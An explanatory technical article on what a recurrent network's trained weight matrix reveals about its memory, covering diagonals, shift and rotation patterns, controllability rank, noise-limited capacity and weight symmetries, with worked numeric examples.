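# Reading a recurrent network's memory from its trained weight matrix

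## What a recurrent weight matrix is and what it could reveal

A recurrent neural network is a program that processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Engineers relied on these networks for speech recognition and translation until transformers, which process a sequence's items all at once, took over most of that work. *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Dobson and Ragni, 2026) describes a renewed interest in recurrent networks since then. Neuroscientists also train small ones as models of how brain circuits hold information.

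The recurrent weight matrix is a table of trained numbers that governs how each hidden state depends on the one before. Researchers often plot it as a coloured grid and look for patterns. A common pattern is a bright diagonal, a line of strong cells from the top left corner to the bottom right. In *Rotational Unit of Memory*, Dangovski, Jing and Soljačić (2017) took this pattern as a sign that their network used almost the whole capacity of its hidden state. What can we learn about a network's memory from a bright diagonal?

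### One step of the update

The simplest recurrent network computes

```
h_t = f(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)
```

Here h_t is the hidden state at step t, a list of the values of the network's N units. The input weights U determine how x_t, the input at that step, affects the hidden state. W is the N × N recurrent weight matrix, and its entry in row i and column j is the weight from unit j to unit i. The list b holds constant offsets. The function f acts on each number separately; a common choice is tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Another matrix, the readout weights V, turns the hidden state into an output. Notation varies between papers (Dobson and Ragni swap U and W), so W in a caption may not mean the recurrent matrix.

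Take two units, no offsets, and a single input number that enters unit 1 with weight 0.3 and does not enter unit 2. Let the recurrent matrix be

```
W = | 0.5   0   |
    | 1.0   0.5 |
```

If the old hidden state is (0.4, −0.2) and the input is 1, the step goes as follows:

```
unit 1:  0.5 × 0.4 + 0   × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 1 = 0.5    tanh(0.5) ≈ 0.46
unit 2:  1.0 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0   × 1 = 0.3    tanh(0.3) ≈ 0.29
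```

The new hidden state is (0.46, 0.29). So far, the input has affected only unit 1. At the next step, with an input of 0, unit 2 receives 1.0 × 0.46 from unit 1 and 0.5 × 0.29 from itself, so the input reaches unit 2 one step after unit 1, through the off-diagonal entry in row 2. The diagonal entries feed half of each unit's value back to that unit. In a linear recurrent network, where f leaves its argument unchanged, the first step would give (0.5, 0.3), and k steps without input or offsets would multiply the state by W^k.

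### Two senses of "store"

*Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (Ba, Hinton and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes what a recurrent network stores in its weights from what it stores in its hidden state. Training changes the weights slowly, over many sequences, and in an ordinary network they then stay fixed. They hold what the network has learned about the task in general. The hidden state changes at every step and holds what the network has kept from the current sequence. In a network with N hidden units, the capacity of the hidden state grows in proportion to N, while that of the recurrent weights grows with the square of N.

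Varty, in *Visualizing RNNs*, trained a three-unit network to predict the next digit of the repeating sequence 1, 1, 0. The digit after a 1 depends on whether that 1 is the first or second of its pair. The trained network's hidden state is (0.72, 0.58, 0.96) at the first 1 and (−0.76, 0.89, 0.95) at the second. The input and all the weights, including W, are the same both times, so only the hidden state records which 1 has just arrived.

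Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016) measured both kinds of storage in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained networks to memorise random yes-or-no labels for random inputs, and found that the weights could store roughly 5 bits per parameter in all the common designs. To measure the hidden state, they gave networks a random list of numbers to reproduce some steps later. The networks succeeded only when they had at least as many units as the list had numbers, so the hidden state can hold about one real number per unit. At those rates, a network with 100 units could store about 50,000 bits about its task in the 10,000 entries of W, and about 100 real numbers about its current input in the hidden state.

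Hidden capacity is how much information about past inputs the hidden state could hold, which is a different kind of storage from the weights shown in a heat map of W. W affects this capacity, but it is only part of the rule that determines what survives from one step to the next. Consider a linear network of 100 units in which every diagonal entry of W is 1 and every other entry is 0. Each unit keeps its value forever, and the heat map shows a perfect diagonal. But if the input weights feed only one unit, the other 99 never hold anything about the input.

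Researchers can also look at the hidden states directly. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ming, Cao and colleagues, 2017) presents a tool that records how each unit responds to each word of a text. The team found that a single word generally changes almost every unit, and that a single unit may respond strongly to a set of words. In networks like these, a single unit probably doesn't correspond to a single item of memory, which is a reason not to interpret W one entry at a time.

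### How a heat map is made

A heat map of the matrix is a square grid in which the colour of each cell shows the value of one entry. Row i contains the weights from the hidden state into unit i, and column j contains the weights on unit j's outgoing connections. Some software stores the transpose, so a band below the diagonal appears above it instead.

Jarne (2024), in *Exploring Flip Flop memories and beyond*, plotted the matrix of a trained network with 400 units and found little visible structure, since most of the weights were close to zero. Jarne still recommends plotting the matrix as a first step because some kinds of structure do show up. For example, the diagonal has a distinct colour if units have no connections to themselves, and whole columns share a sign if each unit can only excite or only inhibit the others. But a matrix that looks like noise may still contain useful information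 that plotting its raw entries doesn't reveal.

The colour scale can create patterns or hide them. Weights fall on both sides of zero, and for such data Crameri, Shephard and Heron (2020), in *The misuse of colour in science communication*, recommend a diverging scale, which clearly separates values on either side of the centre. Rainbow scales create sharp visual edges where the data have none and make real differences elsewhere harder to see, with a visual error that can exceed 7% of the displayed range.

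The range of the colour scale matters at least as much. In a network of N = 400 units, random starting weights typically have a size of about 0.05 (a variance of 1/N). Adding a diagonal of ones makes each diagonal entry about twenty times as large as a typical weight around it, so on a scale from −1 to 1 the rest of the picture fades to the neutral colour. A viewer notices the diagonal but can't add up the faint entries by eye. The squares of 400 entries of size 0.05 add up to 1, the same as the square of the one diagonal entry in that row. If the units vary independently and by similar amounts, the faint entries together affect a unit about as much as the diagonal entry does.

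The order of the units is arbitrary. If they are renumbered, with the rows and columns of W moved together and U, V and b rearranged to match, the network computes exactly what it did before. A bright diagonal survives renumbering because a weight from a unit to itself stays on the diagonal whatever number the unit gets. Renumbering does break up a band beside the diagonal. If unit 1 passes its value to unit 2, unit 2 to unit 3 and so on, the weights form a line just below the diagonal, but after the numbers are shuffled the same chain appears as scattered dots. The absence of a visible band is therefore very weak evidence that the network has no such chain. A visible band also needs careful interpretation. *ReorderBench* (2024), a benchmark for methods that reorder matrices, lists bands among the four commonly used visual patterns but notes a continuing debate about how to interpret them.

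Researchers can order the rows and columns of a weight matrix to make its structure visible. Bowler, Azhar and colleagues (2025), in *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics*, trained networks on a timing task and sorted the units by when each was most active. In the sorted matrix, units with nearby peaks tended to excite one another and units with distant peaks tended to inhibit one another. The order came from the units' activity, so the pattern was not created by arranging the weights to show one. Researchers can also search for an order using the matrix alone. Wulms (2026), in *Noisy Graph Patterns via Ordered Matrices*, describes a search for graphs that arranges rows and columns so that groups of connected nodes appear as rectangles. A search of this type would presumably find some clumps even in a matrix of random weights.

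Even a well-ordered picture of the matrix on a sensible scale shows only direct links, which act within one step. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) examines a trained network whose task called for separate modules. The recurrent matrix did not show these modules, but they appeared clearly when the calculation added up the influence of inputs on outputs along paths of many steps.

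### Eigenvalues, orthogonal matrices and rank

Three ideas from linear algebra describe what a matrix does over many steps, which is mostly what matters for memory.

An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a vector whose direction it preserves. The two-unit matrix above turns (0, 1) into (0, 0.5), so 0.5 is an eigenvalue. In a linear network, a state along that direction halves at every step and falls below a thousandth of its size after ten. An eigenvalue of 1 would keep the state unchanged, and one of 1.1 would multiply it by about 14,000 in a hundred steps. The error signal used in training can shrink or grow in the same way, because it travels back through the same matrix. To prevent this, Arjovsky, Shah and Bengio (2015), in *Unitary Evolution Recurrent Neural Networks*, held every eigenvalue at an absolute value of exactly 1.

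An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. In symbols, WᵀW = I, where Wᵀ is W with rows and columns swapped and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A quarter turn in two dimensions is an example:

```
W = | 0  −1 |
    | 1   0 |
```

The 90-degree rotation matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), then to (−1, 0), and returns it to the start after four steps. It leaves no real direction unchanged, and its eigenvalues are the complex numbers i and −i, which correspond to a quarter turn. A linear network with this matrix and no further input keeps all the information in its state. So does one with the identity matrix, even though a heat map of the rotation matrix shows a blank diagonal and the identity matrix's nonzero entries are all on the diagonal.

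The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its outputs. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) sends any vector (a, b) to a multiple of (1, 2), so its outputs all lie on one line and its rank is 1. It sends the vector (2, −1) to zero. The number of bright cells doesn't determine rank, since all four cells of this matrix are bright, while the 2×2 identity matrix has only two bright cells and a rank of 2. Dobson and Ragni also use stable rank, a smoother count that discounts weak directions.

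### Why gated networks have several matrices

Most of the recurrent networks that people have put to practical use are gated. The two standard designs are the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU). A gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that scales other numbers, and the network computes it afresh at each step from the input and the previous hidden state. In the form that Collins and colleagues give, a GRU ends each step with

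```
h_t = u_t · h_{t-1} + (1 − u_t) · c_t
```

where the dot multiplies unit by unit, u_t is the update gate and c_t is a candidate for the new state. The update gate needs its own recurrent matrix, the candidate needs another, and a second gate, which controls how much of the old state enters the candidate, needs a third. An LSTM has four.

A gated network therefore has several recurrent matrices, and a heat map of a recurrent matrix shows only one of them. Software can obscure this by storing several matrices as one. According to *HyperNetworks* (2016), programmers in practice join all eight matrices of an LSTM, four for the input and four for the hidden state, into one large matrix for speed. PyTorch, a widely used programming library, likewise stacks the input weights of the four parts in a single array.

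The equation itself poses a more serious difficulty. When u_t is close to 1, a unit keeps its old value by copying it directly, and this copying does not appear in any of the three matrices. A GRU could therefore hold a number for a very long time even if the matrix behind its candidate state had an empty diagonal. The network in which Dangovski and colleagues found a bright diagonal is also gated.

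### The test tasks

Four artificial tasks come up again and again in work on recurrent memory.

In the copy task, the network receives ten symbols from an alphabet of eight, followed by a long run of blanks and a marker. It must then output the ten symbols in order. A network with no memory can only guess them, which gives an average loss of 10 ln 8 / (T + 20) for a delay of T steps in Arjovsky and colleagues' version of the task.

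In associative recall, the network receives letter-digit pairs, followed by one of the letters again, and has to output the digit paired with that letter. For the string c9k8j3f1??c, an example from Ba and colleagues, the answer is 9.

In the adding problem, the network receives a long list of random numbers between 0 and 1, two of which are marked, and has to output the sum of those two. A network that always outputs 1 has a mean squared error of 0.167, so a useful result must have a lower error.

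In the flip-flop task, each of several input channels is mostly silent but occasionally delivers a pulse of +1 or −1. The network must keep outputting the sign of the latest pulse on each channel.

These tasks require very different amounts of memory. Ten symbols from an alphabet of eight come to 30 bits, which the network has to hold through the whole delay. The adding problem needs little more than one running total. A flip-flop task with three channels has eight possible memory states, or 3 bits. Jarne trained a 400-unit network on it, while *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) uses 64 units. A network can solve such a task perfectly and leave most of its hidden state idle, so a good score isn't evidence that the network uses all of its hidden state.

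### Kinds of evidence

Researchers use several methods to connect patterns in W to claims about memory. They derive what a hand-built matrix must do, inspect the matrix of one trained network, compare trained weights with the starting weights, or rewrite the matrix in other coordinates. They also set parts of the matrix to zero to see what fails, measure how much information the hidden state holds, and try to predict a network's behaviour from its weights alone.

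## Matrices built by hand, where each pattern has a known meaning

If we set the weights of a linear network by hand, we can calculate what each pattern in the recurrent matrix W does. The example here has four units, no biases and a hidden state that starts at zero. The inputs 3, 1, 4, 1 enter unit 1 one at a time with weight 1, so the input matrix U is the column (1, 0, 0, 0). How much of this sequence can be recovered from the final hidden state alone depends on W.

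### The diagonal

If a unit receives nothing from the other units, each step multiplies its value by its diagonal entry d. After k steps without input, a fraction d^k of the original value remains.

| Diagonal entry | Left after 10 steps | Left after 100 steps | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | 7 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 69 steps |

On a colour scale from −1 to 1, these two entries look almost the same, but one unit holds its value about ten times as long as the other.

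With an entry of exactly 1 nothing fades, and new inputs pile up on old ones. If W is the identity matrix, the four-unit network goes through these states:

```
input 3:  (3, 0, 0, 0)
input 1:  (4, 0, 0, 0)
input 4:  (8, 0, 0, 0)
input 1:  (9, 0, 0, 0)
```

The final state contains the total and nothing else. The inputs 2, 2, 2, 3 would have left the same state.

For the adding problem, Henaff, Szlam and LeCun (2016) gave a solution in *Recurrent Orthogonal Networks and Long-Memory Tasks* that keeps the running total of the marked numbers in a single unit with a recurrent weight of 1. At each step the unit adds max(0, x + m − 1), where x is the input number and m is 1 if the number is marked and 0 if not. This term equals x for a marked number, and it is 0 for an unmarked number because x is never above 1.

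All of this assumes a linear recurrence. If f is tanh, a unit with a diagonal entry of 1 and a starting value of 1 falls to about 0.12 after 100 steps, because tanh shrinks the value slightly at each step. With an entry of 2, a linear unit would grow without limit, but a tanh unit settles near +0.96 or −0.96. It therefore stores one sign indefinitely, which is all that a channel of the flip-flop task requires.

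### The band beside the diagonal

The shift pattern has ones just below the diagonal and zeros everywhere else:

```
W = | 0  0  0  0 |
    | 1  0  0  0 |
    | 0  1  0  0 |
    | 0  0  1  0 |
```

Each unit hands its value to the next, and unit 1 is free for the new input:

```
input 3:  (3, 0, 0, 0)
input 1:  (1, 3, 0, 0)
input 4:  (4, 1, 3, 0)
input 1:  (1, 4, 1, 3)
```

The final state contains the whole sequence, with the latest input first. The matrix with an empty diagonal therefore holds four numbers, while the one with a perfect diagonal holds only one. A fifth input would push the 3 off the end of the chain, erasing it. Dobson and Ragni built their 2026 network around a fixed matrix of this kind.

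Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2023), in *Memory of recurrent networks*, also work through a cyclic version, where an extra entry in the top right corner carries unit 4's value back to unit 1. After four inputs, the state is the same as with the plain shift. When a fifth input arrives, the 3 in unit 4 returns to unit 1 and is added to the new input. The extra entry is easy to overlook in a heat map, but it changes all the eigenvalues. The plain shift has only zero eigenvalues, even though it holds the last four inputs. The cyclic shift is orthogonal, and its eigenvalues 1, i, −1 and −i all have an absolute value of 1.

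### Rotation blocks

A two-by-two rotation block turns the values of a pair of units by a fixed angle at every step. An input that arrived k steps ago has turned k times, so its angle, or phase, records its age. Put two blocks on the diagonal, one that turns by 45 degrees and one that turns by 135, and let the input enter the first unit of each, so that U is (1, 0, 1, 0):

```
W = | 0.71  −0.71   0      0    |
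    | 0.71   0.71   0      0    |
    | 0      0     −0.71  −0.71 |
    | 0      0      0.71  −0.71 |
```

The inputs 3, 1, 4, 1 now produce the final state (1.71, 5.95, 0.29, 3.95). No single unit holds any of the four inputs, but all four can be recovered. For example, weighting the four units by −0.71, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.71, adding them and halving the result gives the first input, 3. After four steps, both blocks have turned an input to the opposite of its starting direction, so a fifth input mixes with the negative of the first.

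Henaff and colleagues solved the copy task with many such blocks. Each symbol enters as its own random direction. With S symbols and a delay of T steps, each block turns at each step by a randomly chosen multiple of 1/(T + S) of a full circle, so the blocks turn at different rates but all return to their starting positions after T + S steps. The first symbol is then back in its original direction, where the readout weights can detect it, while the others are still scattered. The second symbol returns one step later, and the rest follow in order. The scattered symbols interfere slightly with the readout. With d blocks, the squared size of this interference is about (S − 1)/d, compared with 1 for the correct symbol, or 0.07 for ten symbols and 128 blocks. One extra unit with a diagonal entry of 1 keeps a running total that makes the network output blanks until the marker arrives.

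The identity matrix is also made of rotation blocks, all with an angle of zero. Henaff and colleagues describe the matrices for adding and copying as opposites, because adding needs all the angles to be equal and copying needs them spread evenly around the circle. With an identity matrix, the ten symbols would be added together and their order lost. A bright diagonal therefore suits the adding problem but is useless for copying, at least in a network with no other mechanisms.

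Bits are a better measure of this kind of storage than steps. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017), in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, analysed networks that represent symbols as random vectors and add them up, using a recurrent matrix that preserves vector length. They derived a capacity of about half a bit per unit, so the 30 bits of the copy task would take about 60 units.

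### A test for how many inputs the state holds

In each of these examples the final state is a weighted sum of the four inputs:

```
h_4 = U x_4 + WU x_3 + W²U x_2 + W³U x_1
```

Side by side, the four columns form the matrix [U, WU, W²U, W³U]. If they are independent, the rank is 4, and only one input sequence could have produced a given state, so a linear readout can recover that sequence. If the rank is lower, different sequences end in the same state. For the identity, all four columns are (1, 0, 0, 0), so the rank is 1. For the shift, they are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), so the rank is 4.

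The test depends on U as well as W, though no choice of U rescues the identity here. If the input enters every unit, the final state is (9, 9, 9, 9), the same total four times over. (With four separate input streams, one per unit, the identity would hold four totals.)

Control engineers call this the controllability matrix. Jaeger connected it to recurrent networks in 2002 through memory capacity, which is the share of the delayed input's variance that the best linear readout can reconstruct, summed over all delays. The total can't exceed N, and Jaeger showed that it reaches N exactly when the network passes the controllability test. *Memory and forecasting capacities of nonlinear recurrent networks* (2020) extends this result by showing that the memory capacity of a linear network with uncorrelated inputs equals the rank of the controllability matrix.

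Matrices normally pass the rank test. If all the entries of W and U are drawn independently from continuous distributions, the rank is N with probability 1, as Ballarin and colleagues explain. The identity matrix is one of the rare matrices that fail.

### A diagonal that passes

A diagonal matrix can also pass if its diagonal entries differ. Let W have 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let the input enter every unit with weight 1. A unit with diagonal entry d ends at 3d³ + d² + 4d + 1, so the final state is (7.597, 6.376, 5.319, 4.408). These values give four points on one cubic curve, which is enough to determine its coefficients, and those are the inputs 3, 1, 4 and 1. *Universality of Linear Recurrences Followed by Non-linear Projections* (2023) shows more generally that with N distinct diagonal entries and input to every unit, the state determines any sequence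 of up to N inputs.

Reading the inputs back is another matter. The formula for the first input is

```
x_1 = (h_1 − 3 h_2 + 3 h_3 − h_4) / 0.006
```

which amounts to readout weights of about 167, −500, 500 and −167. On the exact state it returns 3. If we round the state to one decimal place, (7.6, 6.4, 5.3, 4.4), it returns about −17. The same rounding error in the shift network would move the answer by at most 0.05.

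Stable rank, which discounts weak directions, picks up the difference:

| Recurrent matrix | Input enters | Final state | Rank of [U, WU, W²U, W³U] | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | unit 1 | (9, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Shift | unit 1 | (1, 4, 1, 3) | 4 | 4 |
| Two rotation blocks | units 1 and 3 | (1.71, 5.95, 0.29, 3.95) | 4 | 4 |
| Diagonal 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | all units | (7.60, 6.38, 5.32, 4.41) | 4 | 1.02 |

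A diagonal pattern alone therefore doesn't show how many numbers a network can remember. A network with a purely diagonal matrix of this size can hold four numbers, only one, or four in principle but about one in practice, depending on whether the diagonal entries differ, how the input enters and how much noise there is.

### How memory grows with size when there is noise

White, Lee and Sompolinsky (2004), in *Short-Term Memory in Orthogonal Neural Networks*, worked out what happens in larger linear networks when random noise of variance ε enters every unit at every step. The input is a stream of independent random numbers with variance 1. For each delay k, the best linear readout tries to reproduce the input from k steps ago, and the memory function m(k) measures the overlap between the reconstruction and the true value:

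```
m(k) = (WᵏU)ᵀ C⁻¹ (WᵏU)
```

C is the covariance matrix of the hidden state. An m(k) of 1 means perfect recall at delay k, and 0 means none. Without noise, the values of m(k) over all delays add up to N, and noise lowers the sum. White and colleagues defined a network's capacity as the first delay at which m(k) drops below one half.

For a shift register of N units whose links each have weight √α, with α just under 1, the memory function m for an input k steps back is close to 1/(1 + ε(k + 1)) up to k = N − 1, and zero after that, where ε is the noise level. With N = 400 and ε = 0.0001, m is still 0.96 for the oldest of the 400 inputs. At that noise level, each additional unit adds one more step of memory until the chain is about 10,000 units long.

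A plain chain breaks if it loses one unit, so White and colleagues also described a distributed version. It passes the signal through a sequence of N perpendicular directions in the hidden state instead of from unit to unit. Its memory function is identical to the chain's, but its matrix generally has no band because each direction involves many units.

Random orthogonal matrices, scaled down slightly by √α so that old inputs fade, also have long memories. If inputs fade too fast, noise swamps them, but if they fade too slowly, those from more than N steps ago interfere with recent ones. In the 400-unit simulations, capacity peaked at α = 0.98, whereas the shift register kept improving as α approached 1. With a fixed noise level ε, the capacity of a large orthogonal network levels off at about 1/(eε), or 3,700 steps for ε = 0.0001, however many units it has. For capacity to grow in proportion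 to N, both the noise and 1 − α have to shrink as 1/N.

Matrices of independent Gaussian entries did worse, and their capacity did not appear to grow in proportion to N. Without noise they can in principle hold N inputs, as the rank test predicts, but the readout weights needed to recover those inputs grow exponentially with network size, and White and colleagues call this capacity unusable. Ballarin and colleagues interpret the same near-singular matrices differently. Many simulations had reported capacities below N for linear networks, and researchers had tuned their designs to raise a capacity that was already at its maximum. Ballarin and colleagues argue that the shortfall came purely from rounding errors in the calculation. They are right about the theorem, but the position of White and colleagues seems more useful for interpreting a trained network, since a real readout has weights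 of limited size and works at limited precision.

### Memory traces and one-way chains

In *Memory traces in dynamical systems*, Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008) measured memory with the Fisher memory curve, which gives an input's signal-to-noise ratio k steps after it arrived, as a fraction of its ratio on arrival. The sum of the curve over all k is the total capacity. For any normal matrix, meaning one whose eigenvectors can be chosen at right angles, the total is exactly 1, however many units there are. Diagonal, symmetric and orthogonal matrices are all normal.

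For a single unit with diagonal entry d, the fraction left after k steps is (1 − d²)d²ᵏ, because noise builds up in the unit along with the signal. With d = 0.9, the fraction is 0.19 for a fresh input and 0.000005 for one that is 50 steps old. With d = 0.99, the fractions are 0.020 and 0.007. For either value of d, the fractions over all k add up to 1, so a larger diagonal entry lengthens the memory only by making recent inputs harder to pick out. Ganguli says in *Fisher information, compressed sensing, and the origins of sequence memory*, a set of slides on the result, that normal networks in general can only redistribute the signal-to-noise ratio across time.

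A one-way chain is non-normal, and it can do better. If each link multiplies the signal by a gain g, the fraction after k steps is

```
g²ᵏ / (1 + g² + g⁴ + ... + g²ᵏ)
```

For a chain of four units with a gain of 1, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or 2.08. With a gain of 2 it is 3.3, because the chain amplifies the signal before later units add their own noise. In long chains of N units, the total stays bounded if the gain is below 1, grows like log N if the gain is 1, and grows in proportion to N if the gain is above 1. No network of N units can have a total above N. Ganguli and colleagues showed that a network reaching this bound must contain a feedforward chain, possibly hidden, with input weights that match it.

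A 400-unit chain with a gain of 1 scores only about 6.6 on this measure, but it can still recall 400 inputs almost perfectly, as above, because the noise is so small. At ε = 0.0001, a fresh input has a signal-to-noise ratio of 10,000. The oldest input in the chain has 1/400 of that ratio, or 25, which gives an m of 25/26, or 0.96.

Saturation limits how much a chain can amplify a signal. A gain of 2 over 100 links would multiply the signal by about 10³⁰, which saturating units such as tanh units can't carry. Ganguli and colleagues put the memory limit for a saturating network of N units at about √N steps. A chain whose layers get steadily wider can reach this limit by spreading the growing signal over more units. In their example, about 9,000 units in 135 layers hold 135 steps.

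The ranking of patterns also depends on the inputs. If most inputs are zero, a nonlinear reconstruction can use this to recover more than N steps of input from N units. Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2010), in *Short-term memory in neuronal networks through dynamical compressed sensing*, found that orthogonal networks benefit from this but feedforward chains do not, because a chain of N units has discarded everything older than N steps. In a simplified random model with 1% of inputs nonzero, the reconstruction stayed well correlated with the true inputs for up to 4N steps.

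### A shift register that training found

In one early experiment, networks learned one of these weight patterns through training. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning internal representations by error propagation*, trained networks of three or five units in which any unit could connect to any other. They set the units to a pattern of ones and zeros, let the network run for two steps, and trained it to end with the pattern shifted two places to the left, with the leftmost values wrapping round to the right. The training target did not specify the state after the first step, and the networks learned to shift the pattern by one place per step. All the weights went to zero except those from each unit to its left neighbour and the one from the leftmost unit to the rightmost. Learning took fewer than 200 passes through the possible patterns.

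This happened every time, but only when the researchers forced every unit's offset to be negative, so that units stayed off unless another unit turned them on. They report in a footnote that other solutions are possible without this constraint. For example, a network may shift the pattern and also swap every one and zero, then swap them back on the next step. Such a network matches a shift register after any even number of steps but not after an odd number.

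*Recurrent shift register* by cybertronai, an informal modern rerun of a related task, gives similar results. Its networks had to output a stream of bits at several delays at once, and training included a penalty on the size of the recurrent weights. With three units, 9 of 10 runs reached perfect accuracy and 8 ended with a clean shift matrix; with five units, the counts were 8 and 6. Without the penalty, leftover weights off the chain made the matrix look dense but did not reduce accuracy.

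## Different matrices that compute the same thing

In the cybertronai runs, a dense matrix and a clean shift matrix could reach the same accuracy. Two networks can also have recurrent matrices that look different and still give identical outputs for every input sequence. A pattern that appears in only one matrix of such a pair can't be evidence about what either network computes.

To build such a pair, take a network with hidden state h and give it the new hidden state Sh, where S is an invertible N × N matrix. The weights change to match:

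```
W' = S W S⁻¹      U' = S U      b' = S b      V' = V S⁻¹
```

The new state starts at S h_0. If the old network applies f to a list z at some step, the new one applies f to Sz. As long as f(Sz) = S f(z) for every z, the new state stays equal to S times the old one, and V' cancels the S in the output. Which matrices S satisfy this condition depends on f. A common f is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

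| Change | Works if f is | Weight from unit j to unit i | Diagonal entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renumber the units | any function, the same for every unit | same value, different cell | stay on the diagonal |
| Flip signs of units (s_i = 1 or −1) | odd, such as tanh | s_i s_j w_ij | unchanged |
| Rescale units by positive factors c_i | ReLU | (c_i / c_j) w_ij | unchanged |
| Any invertible S | linear | a mixture of all the entries | can change completely |

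### Renumbering and sign flips

The shift matrix passes values from unit 1 to 2 to 3 to 4. If we give these units the new numbers 3, 1, 4 and 2, the matrix becomes

```
W' = | 0  0  1  0 |
     | 0  0  0  1 |
     | 0  0  0  0 |
     | 1  0  0  0 |
```

The input now enters unit 3, and the sequence 3, 1, 4, 1 leaves the state (4, 3, 1, 1), the same four numbers in another order. Two of the ones in the matrix lie two places above the diagonal. They look like part of a band, but only because of how the units happen to be numbered.

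Of the 24 ways to number four units, one puts the chain's weights just below the diagonal and one puts them just above it. If the starting weights and the inputs treat all units alike, training is no more likely to produce either of these orderings than any other. A tidy band in a large trained matrix therefore suggests that something else fixed the order. In the shift-register experiment of Rumelhart and colleagues, the task fixed it, because each unit had its own position in the target pattern and renumbering the units would have changed the task.

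Sign flips work for tanh because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). In the two-unit network from the first worked example, unit 1 feeds unit 2 with weight 1.0. Flipping unit 2 changes that weight to −1.0 and the state from (0.46, 0.29) to (0.46, −0.29). The readout weight on unit 2 also changes sign, so the output stays the same. In a 400-unit network, flipping 200 units reverses the colour of about half the off-diagonal cells. Saying that one tanh unit excites another therefore means little unless we also know what each unit's positive and negative values represent.

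*Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber, 2024) mentions both symmetries in work on LSTMs. When a unit's sign flips in a gated network, the gates must keep their values, so only that unit's column, including the diagonal entry, changes sign in each gate's recurrent matrix. In the recurrent matrix for a tanh candidate state, the unit's row and column both change sign, so the diagonal entry flips twice and stays the same. The sign of a diagonal entry is therefore meaningful in the candidate's matrix but not in a gate's matrix, where only the entry's size is meaningful.

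### Rescaling, and why the diagonal survives

ReLU allows positive rescaling because max(0, cz) = c max(0, z) for any positive c. Multiplying unit 1 by 10 and leaving unit 2 alone, so that c = (10, 1), gives

```
W = | 0.9  0.2 |      W' = | 0.9   2   |
    | 0.1  0.8 |           | 0.01  0.8 |
```

In the network with matrix W', unit 1's input weights are ten times as large as in the network with W, and its readout weights are a tenth as large. The two networks give the same outputs, but a heat map of W has a bright diagonal, while the brightest cell in a heat map of W' is off the diagonal.

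The product of the two off-diagonal weights is 0.02 in both matrices. Renumbering, sign flips and rescaling all preserve the product of the weights around any closed loop of units, because each unit's factor multiplies the weight into that unit and divides the weight out of it. A diagonal entry is a loop of length one, so it keeps its value, while an off-diagonal entry can change as long as the product around each loop containing it stays the same.

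A one-way chain has no loops, so rescaling its units can make the weights between them as small as we like. Suppose a ReLU shift register receives only positive inputs, and we scale its four units by 1, 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.000001. Every link drops to 0.01, and the band disappears from a heat map with a scale from −1 to 1. A readout weight of a million on unit 4 still recovers the oldest input.

Weights this lopsided are unlikely if training penalises large weights. In the two-unit example, a penalty on the squared entries of W alone would be smallest with both off-diagonal entries at about 0.14. Researchers can also remove the ambiguity by multiplying each w_ij by the typical size of unit j's activity and dividing by that of unit i, because rescaling the units leaves the result unchanged.

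### When the outputs determine the weights

If two continuous-time networks use the same nonlinear f and their outputs always agree, then, apart from degenerate cases, they must have the same number of units and the same weights, up to renumbering the units and, if f is odd, flipping signs. Albertini and Sontag (1993) proved this in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*. They proved essentially the same result for discrete-time networks with an odd f in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*.

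The nonlinearity matters even for a single unit. Suppose an input u enters with weight b, and the unit's value is multiplied by c to give the output. If the unit is linear, the output is cbu, which depends only on the product cb, so b = 1, c = 2 gives the same output as b = 2, c = 1. With tanh, an input of 1 gives 2 tanh(1) ≈ 1.52 in the first case and tanh(2) ≈ 0.96 in the second. In general, c tanh(bu) has slope cb and third derivative −2cb³ at u = 0. Their ratio determines b², leaving only the sign of b open.

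With many units, the output after one step is a sum of tanh curves, one per unit. Albertini and Sontag show that curves with different input weights are linearly independent, so two networks can produce the same sum only if each curve in one matches a curve in the other. This pairs the units of the two networks and determines U and V. The outputs for longer input sequences then determine W. A network of n units has 2ⁿ n! equivalent copies, or 384 for four units and about 10¹⁸⁸ for a hundred. The diagonal entries of W are the same in every copy, though their order may differ.

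The proof for step-by-step networks assumes that the network has no offsets and starts from zero, that every unit receives some input directly, that no two units have the same input weights up to sign, and that every unit feeds some output. W and U must also pass the controllability test that the identity matrix failed with a single input. In *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*, Albertini and Sontag replaced the controllability condition with observability, which requires that any two different hidden states can lead to different outputs. That version can cover a tanh network whose W is exactly the identity.

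Random weights almost always meet these conditions, but trained weights may not, especially after a penalty or pruning has driven some of them to zero. A shift register whose input enters only unit 1 already breaks one of them. The exceptions can also change the diagonal. Suppose two tanh units have the same input weights and the same starting value, and receive nothing from other units. Then these three matrices do exactly the same thing:

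```
| 0.5  0.3 |      | 0.8  0   |      | 0    0.8 |
| 0.5  0.3 |      | 0    0.8 |      | 0.8  0   |
```

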